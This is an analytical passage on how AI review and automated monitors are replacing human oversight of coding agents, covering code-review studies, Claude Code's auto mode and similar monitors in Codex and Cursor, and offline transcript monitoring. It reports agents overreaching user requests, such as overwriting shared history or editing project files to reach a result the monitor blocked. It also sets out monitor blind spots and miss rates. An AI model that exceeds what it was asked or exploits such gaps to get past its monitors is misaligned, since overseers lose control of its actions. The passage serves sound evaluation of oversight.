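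The subtraction is valid only if the adopters would also have gained four without the tool. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but they can't rule out something else that began at the same time. If maintainers turn on an AI reviewer because a big release is about to bring many changes, researchers using this method will attribute the release's effect to the tool.

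People also adopt tools at different times, and those who adopted early can make a bad comparison group because the tool's effect on them may still be growing. Suppose a tool raises output by two pull requests in the first month of use, four in the second, and so on. When a late adopter gains their first two, an early adopter gains another two, so comparing them suggests that the tool does nothing. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing new adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet.

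### A company told to double its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at the software company whose technology chief had asked for twice the output. They estimated the causal effect of AI coding tools on output by comparing developers who started using the tools with those who hadn't. They did not estimate the causal effect of AI review on human review.

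The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused a good part of this increase, but how much is unclear. When He and colleagues compared adopters with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that adoption raised output by about 22%. Two methods that exclude early adopters from the comparison group gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The study's main estimate, which lets the gain grow with use, is 46% by April 2026, but productive developers may use AI more, which would inflate that figure. In the other direction, 36 of the 113 developers counted as never adopting AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

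Human review fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests and AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, but these figures cover the whole company, so they have no comparison group. The output target and several new AI models arrived over the same months, and any of these could have changed how people reviewed. He et al. therefore present the review trends as descriptive.

Some of the replacement was deliberate, though. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Slow human review may explain why. Before output took off, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

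People don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing.

The records show no sudden drop in quality either. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written changes. Within a week of merging one, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. That looks more like a general increase in activity than repair of the AI-written change. However, neither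 measure captures flaws that nobody has noticed, and the OpenSSL bugs that AI tools found had gone unnoticed for decades.

### Human review shrank in share and grew in amount

People reviewed a smaller share of the company's pull requests but a larger number of them, both in total and per engineer. If output per engineer exactly doubles, then for every 100 pull requests an engineer used to open, the number that people review rises from 89 to 136 (68% of 200), and the number that no person reviews rises from 11 to 64.

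We can split the reviewed changes further, because He and colleagues separate reviews that contain a written comment from approvals that don't.

| Per former pull request | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Human approval without comment | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| No human review | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Nearly all the extra human review consists of approvals without comment. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers also had more to read each time, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though a silent approval can still follow careful reading.

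He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. That matches the growth in all pull requests (3.1-fold) divided by the growth in reviewers (1.5-fold), so the figure includes pull requests that nobody reviewed. If we count only the pull requests that people reviewed, the load rose about 1.6-fold.

Safety depends on how many harmful changes get through, which depends on the AI reviewer as well as on people. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes are harmful, people catch 60% of the harmful ones they review, and the AI reviewer catches 50% of the harmful ones it reviews. Suppose also that the two reviewers' coverage and misses are independent. Before output doubles, about 4.2 of 10 harmful changes would get past both, and afterward about 6.9 of 20 would. The share that gets through falls from 42% to 34%, but the company still merges more harmful changes in total. To keep the total from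 rising, the AI reviewer would have to catch about 77% of the harmful changes it reviews, up from 50%.

That calculation had to assume that human and AI reviews were independent, because the two published shares aren't enough to work out how many pull requests got any review. After the change, people reviewed 68 of every 100 pull requests and an AI reviewed 84. If the AI reviewed all 68 that people did, 84 got some review. If it reviewed all 32 that people skipped, all 100 did. By the same reasoning, coverage before the change was between 89% and 100%. Total coverage could therefore have fallen by as much as 16 points or risen by as much as 11.

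The shares establish that between 16% and 32% of pull requests had only an AI review by the end. There is some reason to expect a figure near the top of that range, because automatic approval sends changes to the AI instead of to people, which reduces the overlap between AI and human review. But a repository with few rules might skip both kinds of review, which increases the overlap. The company could settle the question by counting the pull requests that had only a human review, only an AI review, both or neither.

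### Copilot's reviewer brought maintainers more work

Xu and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of AI review itself. They studied 3,937 fairly popular GitHub repositories, written mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in 2025, and it reviewed pull requests for 689 of the maintainers in the study. Another 1,902 maintainers had no recorded Copilot review.

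After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than the comparison group, with about 14% more review comments on each. They had more to review because submissions rose by about 8% from people and about 5% from bots. This is the volume effect that theory predicts when checking gets cheaper. The effect was small in absolute terms, since the average maintainer in the sample reviewed one or two pull requests a month and the estimate works out to roughly one extra every four months. The comment count may include Copilot's own comments, so the 14% doesn't necessarily show that people wrote more.

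Human submissions jumped in the first month after adoption, fell back to their earlier level, and eventually dropped below the comparison group's, while bot submissions kept rising. Xu and colleagues think contributors were enthusiastic at first and later handed more of their work to automated agents.

The first-month jump could simply reflect a busy month. A maintainer counts as adopting only when Copilot reviews one of their pull requests, which is more likely in a busy month, and quieter months tend to follow busy ones. Xu and colleagues leave out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request to reduce this problem, but the rest of the busy period stays in the data. The steady rise in bot submissions is harder to explain this way, though it may partly reflect projects that turned on Copilot's coding agent at about the same time as its reviewer.

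The main estimates compare maintainers who had adopted Copilot review with everyone who hadn't adopted it yet, including those who adopted it later. Including later adopters is sensible because they probably resemble early adopters more than people who never adopt do. But maintainers count as untreated as long as Copilot hadn't reviewed their pull requests, so the comparison group may include some who used another company's AI reviewer. This could hide part of the effect of AI review in general.

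Adopters also varied in how much they used the tool, and some switched it on and off, so Xu and colleagues ran another test based on the share of each maintainer's pull requests that Copilot reviewed in a given month. They report the same pattern, a brief spike in human submissions and a lasting rise in bot submissions. However, the table marks the estimate for human submissions as highly significant, while the printed estimate of 0.216 and standard error of 0.234 would make it indistinguishable from zero, so one of those entries must be wrong. The results held when the researchers excluded work that repository owners did on their own projects.

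Copilot's review may have saved some time on each human-written change. At any given moment, an open pull request that a person had written and Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged than one Copilot hadn't reviewed. A bot's pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 21% less likely to be merged than one Copilot hadn't reviewed. People had written most of the unreviewed pull requests, so the 21% difference may only reflect that maintainers are slower to merge bots' work.

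### Two companies' own figures

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied the software division of the home appliance maker Beko, which began using an AI reviewer built on GPT-4 in November 2023. They compared 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 made after the tool arrived. Human reviewers wrote 0.31 comments per pull request before and 0.28 after, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI reviewer wrote 3.65 comments per pull request.

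The three projects went in different directions.

| Beko project | Human comments per pull request | Average time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 0.14 to 0.29 | 2 h 48 min to 4 h 38 min |
| Management platform | 0.37 to 0.08 | 6 h 6 min to 3 h 7 min |
| AI solutions hub | 0.50 to 0.49 | 20 h 22 min to 30 h 51 min |

On the management platform, people commented far less and changes closed in half the time, as we would expect if AI were replacing human reviewers. On the sales portal, human comments doubled. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the tool caused either change. A new team member or a different kind of work could also explain them. Much of the later data also came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The safest conclusion is that adding an AI reviewer had no uniform effect on human comments, at least with the models of 2023 and 2024.

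After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This is a larger jump, but the company gives less detail and doesn't say who wrote the comments in the second figure. The AI reviewer found something to report in 31% of small changes and 84% of large ones, so its own comments could account for the whole 54%. People might be commenting as much as before, more, or hardly at all.

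The company also says that code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year. If the number of pull requests also tripled, then for every 100 pull requests there were before, the number with substantive comments rose from 16 to 162, and the number without them rose from 84 to 138. The amount of code without substantive comments can therefore grow even when the share of pull requests that receive them rises greatly.

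At launch, Anthropic's reviewer cost $15 to $25 per review on average, compared with $0.48 per pull request at Beko. A team with 400 pull requests a week would pay $6,000 to $10,000 a week. That may still be less than paying a senior engineer for an hour on each change, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes commenters who doubted that busy teams could afford it. Reviews cost this much because several agents search for bugs in parallel and then try to verify each one. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare but doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

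### Why the results differ

Whether AI review replaces human reviewers depends largely on who can approve a change. When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer, the tool couldn't approve anything, so every pull request still needed a person. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explained that people at Anthropic reviewed everything at first. The team then stopped requiring human review for files where it found that the AI reviewer was catching every issue. The people responsible for the most critical code still approve changes to it by hand.

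Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes a similar arrangement across the company in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Claude approves and merges some of the rest, and people check a sample of its approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Claude's reviews first added to human review and later replaced some of it, so a study that ended at the launch would have missed the replacement.

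Clinton also reports that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If people reviewed those changes at the time, the AI can catch a useful share of the bugs that people miss. But this figure may overstate how well the AI reviewer catches new bugs, since Wu says the team adds pull requests that caused incidents to the tests used to improve it.

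Vercel, a company that hosts websites, went further. People used to approve every pull request in its largest repository. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an AI model now labels each one as high or low risk and automatically approves most of the low-risk ones. Pull requests per author rose by 46%, but people review only 42% of them, so human review fell in amount as well as in share, to about 61% of its former level per author. The average reviewer's load dropped from 13 pull requests a week to about five.

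The system costs about five cents per assessment, partly because the model only checks whether a change touches something dangerous, such as payments or passwords, and not whether the code works. Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. At the latter rate, we would expect two or three reverts among the 671, and would see none about 7% of the time by chance. Engineers could also ask for a review when they felt unsure about a change, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The result is consistent with skipping these reviews having done no harm, but the sample is too small to show it.

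Reviewers seem to have put the time they saved into high-risk changes. They started reviewing large ones after 9 hours instead of 25, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6% to 27%. The AI's warnings may have prompted some of those concerns. One change caused an incident during the trial. A person had approved it even though the model flagged it as high risk.

People may read code less closely once an AI also reviews it, even if they still have to approve it. Atlassian, which makes project management software, tested its own AI reviewer in more than 1,900 repositories for a year. People still made the final decision but wrote 35.6% fewer comments. The company presents this as time saved, and it may well be, if the AI made the routine remarks first. About 39% of the AI's comments led to a change in the code, compared with 44% of human comments. But the company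 announced these figures to promote a product, and fewer comments could equally mean that people had started leaving the checking to the AI. One Beko developer worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

Pressure for output also pushes people toward less thorough reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Among those who could compare, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% felt it less often. 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said less often. An interviewee quoted in the paper complained that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

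At that company, 78% of those asked said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet those who used it found it slightly harder, on average, to keep up with the volume of changes. This suggests that developers used the time they saved on each review to do the next one, much as developers seem to have done at the company He and colleagues studied. It doesn't show that the tool made things worse, because developers with too much to review are probably the most likely to try an AI reviewer.

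A target for output doesn't have to reduce human review as much as it did there. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, set out to double its productivity. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an AI now approves 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. If people reviewed every change before and the number of changes doubled, they now review 62% more changes than they used to. Intercom also reports that AI-written code is reverted far less often than human-written code (about 0.5% against 5.4% on its servers). But this compares code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. Agents now drive over 93% of the company's pull requests, so people may be writing only the unusual and difficult ones.

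How much people reviewed before the AI was introduced matters at least as much. At Beko, people wrote an average of 0.31 comments per pull request, so at least 69% of pull requests had none and the AI had few comments to replace. At Vercel, people had approved 52% of changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. An AI that takes over approvals like these may remove little real checking. The company He and colleagues studied had more human review to lose, since people had been commenting on 39% of its pull requests.

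Comments and approvals are only an indirect measure of what people catch. Clinton says that Anthropic tests each new AI reviewer by trying to slip malicious changes past it, and requires human approval for its comments until Anthropic trusts it. A company could measure what people catch directly by testing its human reviewers with the same changes, which would show how much protection it loses when it lets the AI approve code. It could also let the AI approve changes in a random half of its repositories, so that it wouldn't need the parallel trends assumption. None of the studies here used either method.

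## Approving agent actions: human clicks against an automated check

Code review happens after an agent finishes a piece of work. By then the agent may have run hundreds of commands, and one that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code. Many tools therefore ask the user to approve certain actions before the agent takes them.

People seem to be involved in most of what agents do, at least loosely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, that customers' agents took using Claude models. Based on each action's context, Claude classified 73% as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible.

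The 73% is probably too high as a measure of direct oversight. When the researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. However, some customers may have people check the work later, which the data wouldn't show. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. The 0.8% is still a concern, since an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take about 80 that nobody can undo.

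Anthropic has data on whole Claude Code sessions from early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

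Interrupting an agent is a real form of oversight, but it mostly catches misunderstandings and missing context rather than dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone watching can stop an agent from following a bad plan, but a deletion may finish before they can interrupt it.

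By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with the checks off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some of these commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python, which leaves little to approve because a Python script can do almost anything the user can.

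People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This measure is broad because it includes anyone who was lax about even one of seven types of action. For any single type, the share ranged from 21% (reading passwords and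 other secrets) to 36% (using the internet or connected services).

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a monitor. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can usually inspect and undo later. The monitor checks nearly all other actions, including most shell commands, before they run.

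The automated check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case in a slower second check before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second check cut that to 0.4%. If all 10,000 actions were harmless, that is a drop from about 850 wrongly blocked actions to about 40.

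The second look also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. The fast filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

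In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not agreed to. A careful human reviewer has an advantage here because the person approving the command also made the request and knows what it meant.

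The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions, so a persuasive excuse from the agent or an instruction hidden in a web page can't influence its decision. But the monitor sometimes lacks information as a result. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

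Two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, have similar checks. Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project and run local commands but can't use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. An automated monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route for four of those, so only three interrupted the user, compared with all 720 under manual approval. The monitor caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach.

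OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". So the Codex monitor only replaces human review for users who used to answer the approval prompts, but it adds oversight for those who had given the agent full access to avoid them.

Cursor's monitor can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The 4% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.4% for auto mode, because Anthropic's figure counts only mistaken blocks, while Cursor's includes correct ones and leaves out actions that its sandbox and standing rules had already handled.

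### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval is an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

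The testers refused 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that a tester refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

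The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the monitor missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' misses had been independent of the monitor's, we would expect them to have caught about 16. The commands that got past the monitor were evidently harder for people to spot as well, so people may catch fewer of its misses than a firm would hope.

Together, the testers and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. The gain was small partly because the testers and the monitor missed many of the same commands. But even if their misses had been independent, adding the testers would have raised the rate only to 90.5%, because the testers caught so few overall. A reviewer who caught 90% of the 116 commands the monitor missed would have raised it to nearly 99%.

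The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. This is better evidence of habituation than the rising approval rates Yu and colleagues found in code review. Those rates may have risen because the agents' code improved, whereas a planted command is equally dangerous throughout a session. Some of the decline could still come from differences between people, since testers who click quickly will get through more prompts.

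The 13.6% may not apply directly to ordinary users, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. Each tester saw only one planted command, which gives a decent average but can't show whether a minority of people are reliably careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't compare false alarms.

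The monitor's 89% catch rate has problems too. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which should suit the monitor because its known weakness is judging consent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, most of the 116 misses could come from a handful of them, and the 89% would be much less certain than it would be with 1,053 different commands. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in a good result. Still, these problems can't fully explain a gap of 75 points, at least for obvious dangers and distracted users.

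People do much better in other conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

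That is over four times the testers' rate, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. The prompts described each action in plain language instead of code, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. In real use, a harmful request might come once in thousands of prompts. The overreach was also milder, and some people may have wanted the actions they approved. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, people blocked 68%.

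A second group in the same experiment had a model screen the actions first. The model passed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, because users approved the rest. The difference between the two groups is small and could be chance, but the second group's result shows how much depends on what happens after an alert. Auto mode normally blocks the action and sends the agent to look for another route, so it doesn't lose half of the overreach it detects to user approvals.

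Yan also let a third group write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of all overreach, less than either of the other groups.

### Vaguer requests and hidden effects

Monitors do worse when the danger is less obvious. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but its scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far.

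Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When an agent couldn't run the usual cleanup command, it often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the monitor still missed 70% of the overreach and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless actions. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be hard, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday work, but it is a reason not to assume that the 89% carries over to vague instructions. People clicking through prompts might have done just as badly on these tasks.

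A command can also be dangerous in a way its text doesn't reveal. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a separate file in the project determines what it deletes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave an agent 682 tasks that could each end in a specific harm. With no approval step, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. On a second set of tasks, where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%.

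These numbers are at best a rough guide to the product, because the researchers used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the monitor, and did the runs without approval in different software. They also made a cleaner comparison by swapping only the monitor. Their alternative monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, records what the command does, and has a model judge the recorded effects. Inside Claude Code, the swap cut harm on the second set from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the new monitor blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. It can't try out actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email.

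Human approval can also miss what the text of a command doesn't show, since the user sees the same command in the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts behind a good number of real problems. Replacing a person with a monitor loses little protection against hidden effects unless that person would have opened the file to check.

Anthropic's data from real use favour auto mode, but they are harder to interpret than the experiment. The company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions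 and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, for example, the flagged sessions would include about six seriously harmful ones per 10,000 under manual approval and seven under auto mode. People may also choose auto mode for safer work.

The tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, show even less about the monitor. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the models themselves. Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more outside confirmation. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing, which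 would look like a normal step.

### From a safer shortcut to the default

Auto mode's intended users changed within five months. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 24, 2026), Anthropic offered the tool as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Its engineers wrote at the time that the tool was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. They said it was meant for people who skipped the checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble.

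Anthropic made auto mode available to all users in July. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

The monitor improved during this time. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attack it with synthetic examples, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after changes. But the standard of comparison changed more. In March, the company compared the monitor with both no checks and careful approval, and conceded that it might do worse than careful approval. By August, the question was whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The tester experiment answers the August question fairly well,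 but the monitor might still do worse than careful approval.

### Who gains and who loses

Whether the new default improves oversight depends on how people worked before. Suppose users' agents attempt 2,000 dangerous commands. A quarter occur in sessions with the checks switched off, 60% go to people who click through prompts and catch 13.6%, and 15% go to careful people who catch 95%. The 60%, 15% and 95% figures are invented. The table shows what happens if everyone moves to auto mode, first at the 89% detection rate from the tester experiment and then at the 19% rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests.

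| How the user worked before | Dangerous commands | Caught before | Caught at 89% | Caught at 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks switched off | 500 | 0 | 445 | 95 |
| Clicked through prompts | 1,200 | 163 | 1,068 | 228 |
| Read prompts carefully | 300 | 285 | 267 | 57 |
| Total | 2,000 | 448 | 1,780 | 380 |

In the first row, the monitor checks actions that nobody checked before. In the second it replaces nominal review, and in the third it replaces careful review. The better monitor roughly quadruples the total caught, and in the third row it catches only 18 fewer than careful users did by hand. The weaker monitor catches 228 fewer in that row, which is more than it gains in the other two, so the total falls. If careful users kept approving by hand and everyone else switched, even the weaker monitor would raise the total, to 608.

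Changing a default doesn't affect everyone, though, and it affects the wrong people first. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a mode that the user selects when starting a session or saves in their settings overrides the default, so people who deliberately switch off the checks can carry on as before. Careful users are more likely to have kept the old default, because it already asked for approval, and so may end up in auto mode without choosing it. If the 500 commands in the top row stay unchecked, the better monitor catches 1,335 instead of 1,780. That is still three times as many as before, but nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing nominal review.

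Auto mode still extends oversight somewhat, because it sets aside rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, such as those approving everything run through Python. For the many users who had written such rules, the monitor now checks commands that nobody was reviewing.

It is hard to say how many careful users there are to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 48% of practitioners said they read requests carefully. If they caught 95% of dangerous commands and everyone else caught none, the group would catch 45%. The testers caught less than a third of that. They were different people in a different setting, but the gap suggests that many users overestimate how carefully they read.

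How carefully people review may also depend more on the action than on the person. In the same survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. If so, an average over all commands understates how carefully people review the important ones. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues found little sign that people save their attention for those commands. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to do so (70% against 43%), and differences in how much they used agents didn't explain the gap.

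Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll company, who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent's code reviews go out to colleagues. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these accounts, so although they show that the arrangement is workable, they aren't evidence that it is common.

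Reviewing by exception should also make people more attentive, because they see a few important prompts instead of hundreds of dull ones. That might not be enough, since the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even at the start of a session. A firm that relies on manual approval for its most important systems should therefore test that approval with planted commands as well.

### Longer runs and more pull requests

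Removing the prompts also lets agents do more. Vorwerck says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. The engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting the next morning. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they switched. Keen users may have adopted auto mode first, and use of coding agents was growing anyway, with Anthropic finding that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

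Suppose the switch causes 25% more work and dangerous commands rise in proportion. Users who clicked through prompts used to let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. With a monitor that catches 89%, about 138 would get through, even after the 25% increase. Agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands as before to leave these users worse off. For careful users, the number getting through would rise from 50 to 138, and the extra work would account for about 28 of the additional 88. With a monitor that catches 19%, even the users who clicked through prompts would be worse off, with about 1,013 getting through instead of 864.

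Longer runs remove some human oversight that approval figures don't capture. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of an agent's turns has to be at the desk to do it, so these interruptions stop overnight. The monitor can still block a dangerous command, but it lets the agent edit project files freely and isn't meant to detect that the whole approach is wrong. Someone has to discover that the next morning, with more pull requests to review.

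## Reading agents' records inside AI companies

An AI agent leaves a record of the messages it received, the commands it ran and the results, so people can check afterwards what it did. But the largest AI companies have far too many records for people to read. OpenAI's agents ran tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, according to the company's March 2026 account of its monitoring. Reading ten million of them at ten minutes each would take about 1,900 people working full-time for all five months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), estimates that Anthropic's agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million records a week. Spending one minute on each would take at least 20,000 people working full-time.

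AI monitors read the records instead. This offline monitoring is the clearest case of expansion, because no company would have hired that many readers.

### From record to response

The process is similar at both companies. A separate AI model reads the transcript of an agent's session and flags suspicious activity, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI. Human reviewers then judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond.

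In March, OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time. It reviewed the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning, usually within 30 minutes of its end. It graded anything suspicious by severity, and the more severe cases went to people.

Anthropic puts another step between the monitor and the reviewers. According to its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff were already using widely, a second stage discards 95% of the main monitor's flags, including common kinds of false alarm. AI models then summarise the remaining flags, and summarise those summaries, to give researchers a short list of the most worrying actions. The researchers review about 50 sessions a week.

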